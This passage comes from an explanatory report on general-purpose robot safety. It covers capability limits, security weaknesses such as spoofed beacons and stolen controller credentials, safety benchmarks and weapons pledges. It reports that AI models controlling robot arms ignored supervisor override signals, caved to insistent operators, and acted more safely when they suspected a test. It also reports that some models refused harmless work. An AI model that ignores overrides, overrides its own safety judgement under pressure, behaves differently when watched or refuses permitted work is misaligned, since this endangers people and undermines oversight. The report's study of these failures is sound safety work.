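| Require safe-shutdown modes | A failing drone coming down on a crowd |
| Require a beacon that announces position and status | People and other machines being unable to tell whether an approaching robot is harmless |

The first policy requires only that the program running the robot be narrow. A general AI could still design that program in advance, including ways to get round unexpected obstacles. Under the shutdown policy, the robot's first priority is to avoid people, its second is to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third is to head for a place to await repair.

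Drone law already contains versions of the last two policies. Perlo and colleagues note that American drones must broadcast their identity, location and altitude, and that British ones must be able to return safely to the ground if they fail or lose contact.

Several of the policies conflict. One blocks wireless signals to the robot, while three others require it to receive them from a human controller, a keep-away transmitter or a shutdown system. Vermeer and colleagues allow an exception for an encrypted channel to an authorised controller. But an attacker who steals the controller's credentials can use that channel too, and Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) lists credentials, cloud services and update channels as likely targets. A control centre that could redirect every robot in a city would be an even more attractive target. Makers could reduce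 the danger by designing the emergency channel so that it can stop a robot or send it to a safe place but can't give it a new task.

Keep-away signals are harder to secure because robots of every make have to obey them. Someone with a counterfeit transmitter could halt work in a warehouse. Beacons have a similar weakness. An attacker who hijacks a robot can make its beacon signal that the robot is harmless, unless the beacon is separate from the computer the attacker controls.

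Wired updates keep attackers from sending malicious software over the air, but they leave a robot exposed to any newly discovered flaw until it next returns to its charging station. If it charges once a day, the wait averages 12 hours even when the fix is ready immediately. Wired updates also don't help if the attacker has already broken into the maker's update server.

### One lifting robot, feature by feature

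One example is a robot that moves frail care-home residents from bed to wheelchair. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that elder-care robots might have a limited range of motion and a weak grip, so that they can't pinch people while lifting them. The other restrictions below illustrate how a designer might apply least functionality.

The robot needs padded arms or a sling, but not fingers. Even a humanoid can carry some things without using its fingers. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a simulated test in which the robot pressed a box between its palms in every successful attempt to put it on a shelf. A hijacker could not make a fingerless robot pick up a knife. But the robot also couldn't hand a resident a glass of water or free a tube caught in the bedding, so a care worker would have to do both.

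Least functionality leaves this robot's most dangerous feature, its strength, in place because the robot needs it to lift people. A machine that can lift a 90-kilogram person can also crush one. The maker can limit how fast and how far the arms move, but lifts will take longer, and the robot won't reach some residents who are lying awkwardly. These limits stop a hacker only if they are physical, such as gears that prevent fast movement, because a hacker can remove a limit that exists only in software.

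The robot could have unpowered wheels, so that a worker has to push it from room to room. A hijacker then couldn't drive it anywhere, but it also couldn't come by itself when someone falls at night. If fetching it adds five minutes to each of 30 lifts a day, staff lose two and a half hours daily.

A robot that helps care-home residents undress might need only pressure and short-range distance sensors to position its arms. Leaving out the camera and microphone would protect residents' privacy, but it would also make the robot less safe, because it couldn't see a grimace or hear someone shout "stop". A stop button would help some residents, though a person with dementia might not use it.

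A small onboard computer could control the arms but could not run a large AI model, so the robot would not understand spoken requests or plan around an unexpected obstacle. It would have to stop and call a worker.

The last feature that could be removed is the network link. Without it, an attacker would have to reach the robot itself or its charging station. But the home would lose remote assistance and remote shutdown, and the maker couldn't improve the robot as quickly with data from thousands of lifts elsewhere. RAND's own sample policies would not allow this, because they require a link for human controllers.

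With these limits, the robot is close to the motorised hoists that care homes already use. A hijacker could still hurt the person in its arms, but could do little else with it. The robot would protect workers' backs but save them little time.

### What specialisation costs

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where robots carry coffee, collect laundry, restock cupboards and make beds, which leaves the staff free to spend time with residents. The lifting robot could do none of these jobs, so the home would need several machines.

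Suppose lifting, laundry and meal delivery each take a robot three hours a day. One general-purpose robot could do all three in nine hours, while three specialised robots would each sit idle for 21. If the general-purpose robot cost $24,000, roughly the average revenue per humanoid in 2025, the specialised ones would have to average less than $8,000 each to be cheaper. Mondaq's *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can’t Ignore With Humanoid Robots* adds that humanoids appeal to businesses because they can in theory work in spaces built for people and can take on jobs that are hard to staff. It also warns that companies quickly come to depend on such robots. In the example above, a breakdown of the general-purpose robot would stop all three tasks.

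Mass production could strengthen the case for general-purpose robots. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that Unitree already sells a home-capable humanoid, the R1, for $4,900. If standard humanoids become cheaper than custom machines, leaving out a feature will cost more than including it. Few makers would then limit a robot to the functions its task needs unless the law required it.

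For now, general-purpose robots are too unreliable for much of this work. Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which nine general AI models each controlled a simulated humanoid. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. Rachman and colleagues point out that even a robot that acts correctly 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Restricting general-purpose robots today would therefore prevent little useful work.

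The downside of such limits will probably grow quickly. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the success rate at putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 95% with GPT-6 Astra. Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said in August 2026 that a breakthrough in robot intelligence could take a decade. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* reports that by October he expected it within one or two years.

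Vermeer and colleagues think restricting capability is the most effective way to reduce the risk, but they concede that they find "few—if any" comprehensive restrictions that would not endanger economic competitiveness. They want new institutions to weigh the costs case by case and cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air travel, as an imperfect model. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, so their proposal amounts to putting the burden of proof on makers and banning the worst combinations. The proposal is most persuasive for features that add danger but little value, such as a weapon mount on a delivery robot, and least persuasive for hands and mobility, which account for much of a general-purpose robot's value.

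### A brain somewhere else

Limiting a robot's onboard computing sacrifices relatively little of its usefulness, because the body stays intact. Vermeer and colleagues reason that a robot without the hardware to run a large AGI model is probably less useful to an attacker who has such a model. But a model can also control a robot from a distant data centre. Astra is far too large to run on a robot, and the experiments with it rely on remote servers. Companies already sell such services. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that developers reach over the internet and that directs a robot by using its movement and navigation programs as tools.

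Delay still limits this approach. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra needed 250 calls, averaging almost 40 seconds each, to direct 30 seconds of simulated walking. The simulation had to pause during these calls, which took about two and three-quarter hours in total. None of five attempts reached the goal. Slowness protects people from a robot that chases them, but much less from one that can do harm without moving quickly, such as by opening a valve.

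Better software is also reducing the delay. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by the evaluation firm Robocurve in which Astra used real arms to stand three bottles upright. New control software cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4 and raised successes from five in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the AI model. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, also improved Astra's results on the simulated RoboDojo tasks without changing the model or the simulated arms. They let Astra keep every image from the attempt, stopped each motion after about 0.8 seconds so that it could look again, and gave it depth estimates and code for calculating positions. Its score rose from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100, so a regulator who had approved the system on its first score would have badly underestimated it.

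A small onboard model can make the remote model more useful. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot Team compared Astra alone with a combination in which a small robot model proposed movements and Astra accepted or corrected them. The combination succeeded in 48% of trials, against 26% for Astra alone and about 16% for the small model in published results. The small model supplied 86% of the movements. So a robot that carries only narrow AI, and therefore obeys RAND's rule, could still become part of a much more general system through its network link.

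The computing limit therefore works only if wireless reception is also limited. Commercial development is heading away from both limits. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its general-model and applications groups, because general models had proved able to control robots directly. The article also reports that Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks robots still need small specialised models that run on board without a constant connection. That design is closer to what RAND wants, provided the robot can do its job with the connection off.

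### Definitions and inspection

A ban on AGI in robot controllers needs a test for AGI, and "any intellectual task that a human can do" is a poor one. A strict reading would exempt Astra from the ban, no matter how much harm it could do with a pair of arms, because it usually fails to build a tower of blocks.

Regulators could limit model size instead. Understanding Robots reports that the largest robot models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and estimates that Astra has trillions. A limit between those sizes would be clear today, but small models are improving, so any fixed limit would need regular revision. In 2025, Google DeepMind already had a model that folded clothes and unzipped bags while running entirely on the robot.

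The word "task" is just as problematic, because if a maker declares that its robot is for "household assistance", almost every feature becomes necessary. The EU's Machinery Regulation has the same problem. As Perlo and colleagues explain, it forbids a machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", so a broad definition would restrict a robot very little. Vermeer and colleagues expect some makers to satisfy the wording of a ban while evading its purpose.

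They also doubt that inspectors could keep up with so many robots. Random sampling would make it easier to catch violations by manufacturers. If 1% of robots break a rule, an inspector who checks 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether there are a hundred thousand robots or a hundred million. But this only works if the inspector can detect the violation, which is easy for an extra arm but harder for software that can change the day after the inspection. Sampling also won't find the one robot that a criminal has modified at home, and inspectors may have no right to enter the homes where many robots work.

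### Rival rules

Other proposals would allow general-purpose robots but restrict how they are used. Perlo and colleagues, who cite the RAND paper, suggest that governments could make it illegal to operate a robot outside the settings for which it was certified, perhaps with robots broadcasting their identity, as drones do, to help enforce the rule. This approach keeps the economic benefits of general-purpose robots, but a hijacker would ignore the certificate and still have a fully capable machine.

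Ingold proposes four risk tiers: stationary assistants, mobile robots without working arms, mobile robots with them, and humanoids in care settings. Ingold admits that the lines will feel arbitrary at the margins. A humanoid that lifts residents belongs in the top tier, but a wheeled machine with padded arms that lifts the same residents seems to belong in a lower one. Ingold also proposes that regulators approve categories of software changes in advance, as they do for some medical devices. This would fill a gap in RAND's plan, whose wired stations control how an update reaches the robot but not what the update may change.

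*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that a model's risks change when someone gives it a body, and recommends that companies in the supply chain coordinate. For example, a company that runs a model remotely could refuse to connect it to certain robots. The company could not safely rely on the model to refuse instead, because general models controlling robot arms rarely refused hazardous orders in the tests described in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026).

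The closest alternative to RAND's principle replaces permanent limits with temporary ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an AI agent have only the capabilities its current task needs, with explicit authorisation for anything more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that this is appealing because a fixed set of permissions broad enough for every job will often be too broad for the current one. It also warns that automatic estimates of what a task needs can be too narrow or too broad.

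Both works concern AI agents in general, but a care-home robot could follow the same rule. It would lock its fingers during a lift and unlock them to serve a meal, so the home could still use one machine for many jobs. An attacker who controlled the robot's main computer could unlock everything, unless the lock were a separate circuit that the computer couldn't override. Even with such a circuit, the attacker could still control the fingers while they were unlocked for a meal.

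## What safety research do general-purpose robots need?

A general-purpose robot needs hands and mobility to be useful, so its makers can't rely on leaving out dangerous parts and must also make the robot use them safely. For decades roboticists had an easier problem, because a factory could surround an industrial arm's fixed path with a cage or a laser tripwire that stopped the arm when somebody came near. Engineers defined safety as staying out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as a collision or a fall. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) credits this definition with decades of progress in controlling cars, drones and four-legged robots.

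A definition of safety that covers only collisions is too narrow for a robot told to "clean the kitchen". The robot could avoid hitting anyone and still mix bleach with ammonia, leave a blanket on a heater or hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. Its software can't detect these dangers from positions and speeds alone. It has to identify the objects and predict what people will do with them, and the harm may come an hour later, when the robot is in another room. Sinha and colleagues call this semantic safety, and they think nobody could list all the rules it requires.

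Contact is also a problem, because household work consists largely of touching things. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched the research organisation Convergent Robotics, point out that existing standards still require fences or similar equipment for most applications involving contact. Self-driving cars offer limited guidance, since their safety rules mainly concern avoiding contact on mapped roads with traffic laws.

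### Why chatbot safeguards may not carry over

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whoever makes it. Requests to robots are harder to classify because the danger can depend on the robot's surroundings. "Pour the water" is harmless if there is a mug under the kettle, but dangerous if someone's hand is there. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots therefore need safeguards that take account of context. Several research groups have shown that safeguards that work in conversation can fail when the same model controls a robot.

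PAISI warns that safeguards designed for text may not work once developers have retrained a language model to control a robot. Developers could train new safeguards on robot tasks, but each example costs far more to produce than a written conversation, so the training could cover fewer situations.

Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) sets out the research agenda in *Beyond alignment*, which has three parts:

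- Developers would write explicit rules, sometimes called a constitution, into the standing instructions that the model receives.
- They would put safety checks at several stages of the system, so that one failure is less likely to cause an accident.
- They would train models on data that includes information about safety.

Written rules are the easiest of these to try, but they help only if the model recognises that a rule applies and then follows it. Fazl Barez, one of the paper's co-authors, emphasises checks that don't depend on the model more than written rules. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) calls for a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These would prevent a blow to the face, but they wouldn't stop a robot from serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

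*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) describes a dataset for teaching robot models to avoid injuring people. At the best setting tested, the trained model still generated unsafe actions 9.67% of the time, and it scored lower than before on some ordinary handling tasks. Good training data is also hard to collect. Sinha and colleagues note that developers mostly record successful attempts, and that recording dangerous ones could put people at risk. Simulating accidents avoids that risk, but the models that generate the simulations are poor at predicting events unlike those in their training data.

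### Testing whether models recognise danger

Google DeepMind has built a series of safety tests called ASIMOV. The first version measured how often a model's decisions agreed with a robot constitution, a set of rules for how robots should behave. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the rules came from large collections of synthetic situations in homes, health care and public places. They may miss dangers that those situations leave out.

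*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. The team used AI models to turn injury reports from emergency departments at a sample of about 100 American hospitals into short scenes. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to name the likely injury, judge its severity and say what a proposed action would do. Five people answered the same questions for each scene, and the team discarded scenes on which the five disagreed, leaving 319. This makes the test's answers reliable but removes the ambiguous cases that a home robot would face.

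GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right kind of injury 92.3% of the time on average. Models were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for predicting an action's effect and 66% for judging the likely severity of an injury afterwards.

Every family of models did worse on video than on text. On 287 generated clips, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini's drop was smaller, but Google's models had generated the clips, which may have helped it. In 56% of clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate was within half a second of the last moment when people thought a robot could have prevented the injury.

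The models did worst at respecting the limits of a particular robot's body. In this part of the test, a model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, then have to point to the objects in a picture that it can safely lift. Over 164 such pairs of pictures and limits, models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More reasoning time helped, and the models that the team trained to reason about such limits beat all the others. But a robot can't reason for long when a child is about to swallow a pill, and the small, fast models that fit on a robot generally scored below the large ones.

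These results are from September 2025, and developers have since replaced all of those models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports that a task is impossible or asks a person for help. *ARC* (2026) objects that such a test covers only the model's behaviour under test conditions. It doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what it may do in a particular building.

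### From recognising danger to acting on it

A model can recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how often this happens. In each of eleven laboratory and household tasks, the instruction sounds harmless, but something in the scene makes it dangerous to follow. For example, someone asks the robot to clear away a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt gave six models the same tasks in six forms, from a written question about an imaginary robot to direct control of a simulated arm. Every form included the information needed to recognise the danger. If a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times.

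Across all six models, the rate of unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe with the simulated arm | Harmless tasks left undone in robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 9–12% |
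| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% across all six forms | 11–31% across all six forms | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 28% |

This affects the choice between onboard and remote computing, because a maker that wants to run the model on the robot needs one it can install, and the smallest open-weight model that Alt tested was also the least safe. The GPT models were much safer but often refused harmless work. Even when the scene offered a safe way to do a dangerous task, they declined or asked a question in 84% of robot-control trials. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way more often than any other model, but in a quarter of the dangerous robot-control trials it first declined and then gave in to the operator, which the GPT models never did.

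In 73% of unsafe trials, the model had flagged the danger before acting. DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured it, and then reported the gas. The model would have passed a test of recognition alone on this task. But in robot control, the models failed to mention the danger in about a third of unsafe trials, so failure to recognize danger is still part of the problem.

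Eleven tasks with one simulated arm are a small sample, and Alt treats the differences between individual models as hypotheses. The objects were always in the same places, so ten repetitions of a task show little about how a model would handle a different kitchen. An AI judge scored the chat answers, while the simulator recorded what the arm did.

Simulation may make models look safer than they are if the models behave better when they detect a test. Convergent Robotics, where Alt works, wants to use real robots for this reason. The evidence for this concern is modest so far. Among trials where Alt could read the model's reasoning, the reasoning mentioned suspicion of a test in only 6% of those with robot control, compared with 19% of those with a single question and answer. However, the open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

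### Keeping motion within a safe set

Classic control theory can still prevent some accidents whatever the AI model decides. A control barrier function is one of its main tools. It assigns each state of the robot and its surroundings a number, *h*, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller then limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

Here γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it must not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the rule therefore stays safe. *h* is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one command that satisfies the rule.

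Suppose a robot's hand moves in a straight line towards a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.3 metres away. If the distance is *x* metres, the engineer can set *h* = *x* − 0.3. Moving at speed *v* towards the person reduces *h* by *v* each second, so the rule becomes *v* ≤ γ(*x* − 0.3). With γ set to 2 per second, the speed limits are:

| Distance from the person | Highest speed towards the person |
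|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 2 m/s |
| 0.55 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 |

If the AI model commands a steady 0.5 metres per second toward a person 1.3 metres away, the controller allows that speed for 1.5 seconds, then starts to slow the hand at 0.55 metres. One second later the hand is about 0.33 metres from the person, and it keeps getting closer to the limit without crossing it. The controller changes the model's command only when it has to, so the robot loses little speed the rest of the time.

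The guarantee depends on its assumptions. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.4 metres per second, the hand has to back away at 0.2 metres per second once it is 0.4 metres from the person. If there is a wall behind the hand, no command is safe. If the camera overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres, the hand may come within 0.2 metres of the person. A real arm also can't change speed instantly, so engineers have to include its braking distance in *h*.

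*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) shows that developers can add a similar safety layer, which keeps motion within constraints, to several existing robot models with little loss of performance. The paper acknowledges that writing the constraints by hand takes expertise and effort. A rule about distance also wouldn't stop a robot from putting the knife in the toy box, because no simple formula distinguishes a toy box from a drawer.

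Researchers are trying to extend the approach to such cases. Some train a model to predict what will happen next and to learn from examples which outcomes are unsafe. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a language model to work out which rules apply in the current setting, then adjusts the robot's plan to satisfy them. The second step can be exact, but if the language model misses a rule in the first, a dangerous plan can pass the check.

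A robot can also ask a person when it is uncertain, but Sinha and colleagues warn that too many questions would overwhelm the people answering. Suppose a robot carries out 500 commands a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The owner would get about ten false alarms for each real one and might soon approve everything without looking. Alt suggests requiring the person to acknowledge the specific danger before the robot complies.

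### Looking inside robot models

Interpretability researchers try to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. In a robot model, they might look for a pattern of activity that appears when the robot moves slowly or when a person is near. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the robot's movement changes. If it does, engineers might be able to slow a robot down without retraining its model, or set off an alarm when the model's activity no longer reflects a person who is in view.

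In 2025, PAISI's founders published what they call the first study to steer robot models this way. They found that concepts the model had learned from text and pictures survived its training on movements, and that these concepts were linked to both how the robot behaved and how the model interpreted its instructions. PAISI thinks no one yet understands how the concepts combine with the model's movement commands. Common methods may also fail on models that use a separate network for motion, and the public robot datasets are small and narrow.

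For now, interpretability is most promising for investigating failures such as those in SayDo, where a model describes a danger correctly and then causes it. Researchers could check whether the model's internal representation of danger affects the part of the model that chooses the robot's movements. Nobody has shown that interpretability prevents accidents with robots.

### Testing recovery and human override

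Some failures will get past all of these defences, so people need to know whether they can stop a robot and find out what happened. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose testing seven properties:

- whether the robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use
- whether it notices when its sensors or connections deteriorate
- whether it recovers safely from failures
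- whether its rules still work in a new setting
- whether it stays safe after an update
- whether it responds to human override
- whether it keeps complete records

The first experiment covered five of these areas, with 25 simulated household scenarios per area. It compared four planners: one that only pursued the task, two modelled on well-known research designs, and one with added checks on permissions, updates and overrides.

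In the override scenarios, a supervisor interrupted the task to stop it or change its limits. The planner with the added checks detected and obeyed every interruption. The simple planner and one of the research designs never detected an interruption and finished every task. The other research design, which writes its own code, detected 56% of interruptions and obeyed 40%.

The planner with added safety checks completed 69.6% of tasks over the whole experiment, against 89.6% for the simple planner. The override scenarios account for almost half of the gap. A robot that stops when told to will leave some tasks unfinished, so a benchmark that counts only completed tasks rewards robots for ignoring orders to stop.

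The experiment provides little evidence about real products. All four planners were simplified stand-ins, and the one that did best had been given the features the benchmark measures. The recovery scenarios were also too easy, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery because blindly trying again rarely broke a rule. A tougher test would include failures where a second attempt makes things worse, such as when a robot pulls harder on a tube caught on a patient.

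Alt and colleagues note that shutting down or reconfiguring a deployed fleet of robots may require visits to many homes, hospitals and warehouses. A permanent network link would be faster, but it brings security and privacy risks.

### How little is spent on safety?

PAISI compares $18.7 billion of private investment with known dedicated safety funding that "rounds to zero". The $18.7 billion is capital that companies raised over several years. It includes about $7.9 billion for companies that focus on models, such as World Labs, which raised $1.23 billion and sees robotics as only one use of its technology. The humanoid makers' share has to pay for motors and factories as well as AI. But the total excludes what large companies such as Google spend on robots from their own revenue.

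PAISI doesn't offer a similar count for safety, but some funding clearly exists. The US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported the work behind *Beyond alignment*. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers, although many concern AI in general. Companies also do safety work that a search for dedicated funding would miss. Eight Google DeepMind researchers wrote the paper on the second ASIMOV benchmark, and the company says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that it combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards.

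As a rough estimate, if robot companies employed 100 specialists in the safety of these models at $500,000 a year each, they would spend $150 million over three years, or 0.8% of $18.7 billion. A team five times as large would bring the share to only 4%. Counting company teams, "zero" is probably too low, but PAISI is very likely right that the spending is lopsided. Companies could settle the question by publishing how many people work on safety and what they cost.

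PAISI is asking for donations, so it has an interest in the answer. It has a seed grant from the training organisation BlueDot Impact and plans to spend its money on 12-week fellowships, two workshops a year and an online course. It argues that few researchers know both robotics and AI safety, and that those who want to learn often lack a robot to work on. Convergent Robotics plans to do research itself, mainly by trying to make advanced systems fail in realistic conditions. The two plans fit together well, because PAISI's fellows will need good tests and Convergent Robotics will need people to run them.

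### Would companies do it anyway?

Companies have strong reasons to fix the failures that customers see, so PAISI doesn't ask donors to fund those fixes. It warns about robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm after sale. Buyers can't easily check for such harm, and an update can change a robot's behaviour overnight. Barez expects companies to put speed ahead of caution until regulators settle who is liable for injuries.

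In SayDo's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were about as safe with a robot arm as in chat, which suggests that at least one company's training carries over to robots. But three other leading models were far more dangerous with the arm than in chat. An outside test revealed this difference, which a buyer couldn't have predicted from the models' behaviour in conversation. Independent testing therefore seems a better use of scarce public and charitable money than work that helps one company improve its own product.

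A more troubling objection is that safety research may speed up the spread of robots. A reliable way to keep robot arms away from people would let factories remove their fences, and makers would sell more arms. If an advance halves the injuries per robot but triples the number of robots, total injuries rise by half. Alt and colleagues concede that the same methods can improve a robot's abilities, but think researchers can favour safety by choosing topics carefully and publishing selectively.

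Safety research can speed up the deployment of robots or slow it, depending on the kind of research. Better collision avoidance removes an obstacle to sales, so companies will pay for it and it will probably speed up deployment. A test that exposes dangerous behaviour gives buyers and regulators a reason to wait. Research on override and record-keeping could have either effect, because it makes robots easier to sell to cautious customers and also easier to withdraw. With billions of dollars already committed to general-purpose robots, holding back safety research would probably delay them only slightly and make them more dangerous when they arrived.

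## Do promises not to build armed robots hold?

Safety research does little good if owners want their robots to cause harm. In 2022, people posted videos of powerful guns strapped to legged robots, and some explained how they had done it. Some of these robots came from companies that soon afterwards promised never to arm their products (Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*).

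In an open letter in October 2022, six companies promised not to build armed robots. Four of them make legged robots: Boston Dynamics (the robot dog Spot), Agility Robotics (the humanoid Digit), ANYbotics and China's Unitree. The other two are Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm that makes wheeled robots for research, and Open Robotics, which maintains software that much of the industry uses. Scott writes in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* that Open Robotics spent a year considering how its technology could harm society before it co-wrote the letter.

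### What the six companies promised

Boston Dynamics and other companies pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They made no exception for robots that a person steers. They also called on lawmakers to prohibit misuse, because they did not think their own commitment was enough. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* includes the full text of the pledge.

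The companies said they would review what customers intended to do with the robots "when possible", and would explore technical features that could make the robots harder to arm. They did not say which customers they would review, what they would do if they found a gun on one of their robots, or who would check that they kept their word.

The companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, so they weren't objecting to other firms' missiles and armed drones. That statement doesn't clearly allow a signatory to sell an armed robot dog to an army, since the pledge makes no exception for government customers. But a signatory can sell an army an unarmed one. Robotics and Automation News (2022) lists uses that Boston Dynamics supports, including inspecting unexploded bombs and suspicious packages.

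The promise also covers only one class of robot and only the companies that signed. In Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand*, Catherine Connolly welcomes the letter but points out that signatories may still work with armies and police on other kinds of robots. Boston Dynamics belongs to the Hyundai group. Another company in the group, Hyundai Rotem, was developing an armed legged robot for counter-terrorism and had based a different military robot on Spot.

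### What the signatories have done since

None of the six companies is publicly known to have sold an armed robot since signing. The promise has probably been easy for some of them to keep. Agility sells mainly to warehouses and factories, and ANYbotics to industrial plants that need inspections, and these customers don't need armed robots.

Boston Dynamics forbids buyers from using its robots to harm or intimidate people, but it still sells to security forces. In 2024, for example, the US Secret Service used one of the company's Spot robots to patrol Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate. That robot was unarmed, so the sale was consistent with the letter.

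Unitree has had the most trouble with how others use its robots. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed robot dogs carrying rifles in an exercise with Cambodia, and observers thought these also looked like Unitree's. The company has said it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. That could be true even if the robots were Unitree's, because anyone can buy one from a dealer and bolt a weapon onto it.

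Reviewing customers would not be expensive. If a company sold 10,000 robots a year to separate buyers and spent an hour reviewing each one, it would need about six full-time employees. But a buyer can lie or resell the robot, and the seller may never find out.

Open Robotics has even less control over how its main product, the Robot Operating System, is used, because its licences let anyone use the software for any purpose, including weapons. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics in December 2022, while a nonprofit foundation kept responsibility for the software. Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023. A new owner that dropped the promise would face bad publicity but no penalty under the letter.

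### Earlier refusals

Clearpath had refused some weapons work eight years before the letter. The other well-known promises both date from 2018.

| Promise | Who made it | What they ruled out | Remote-controlled weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearpath's statement, 2014 | One robot maker | Making armed robots that take the decision away from people | Still allowed |
| KAIST's assurance, 2018 | One South Korean university | Research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Still allowed |
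| Future of Life Institute pledge, 2018 | More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at its launch | Taking part in or supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons | Still allowed |
| Open letter, 2022 | Six robotics companies | Arming their own mobile general-purpose robots or helping others to do so | Ruled out |

Clearpath's co-founder Ryan Gariepy made the 2014 decision not to build armed robots, and the company became the first in its industry to join the international campaign against autonomous weapons, according to *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026). Clearpath said at the time that it would keep serving military customers in areas like logistics and reconnaissance. Gariepy still thinks the technology is not ready for life-and-death decisions, and asks people whether they would let a robot handle all their email.

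The KAIST case is the clearest success. In February 2018 the university opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. In April more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh in Australia, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance, and the researchers ended the boycott within days.

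KAIST gave in because the boycott threatened the cooperation it needed from foreign scientists, and because it had to give up little to meet the demand. The centre stayed open and could still do other military research. The boycott also didn't bind Hanwha, which could pay someone else to do anything KAIST refused to do.

Google DeepMind and Elon Musk were among those who signed the 2018 pledge. It was broader than the 2022 letter because it covered trade and use as well as development, but nobody was responsible for checking that signatories kept it. Also in 2018, Google, DeepMind's parent company, separately promised not to build AI for weapons. DeepMind's signature on the pledge did not prevent Google from removing that promise from its published principles in February 2025.

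### How a promise can work

Robot makers have a commercial reason to keep weapons off their products. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that society would accept robots only if people could trust them. A family that has watched a robot dog fire a rifle may not want any robot dog in the house. However, if five makers protect that trust by refusing to arm their robots, a sixth can benefit from it and still take military orders.

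Customer contracts can make a promise enforceable. A seller whose terms forbid weapons can refuse repairs and software updates to a buyer who breaks those terms. This threat is weak if the robot carries its own software and the owner can find spare parts elsewhere.

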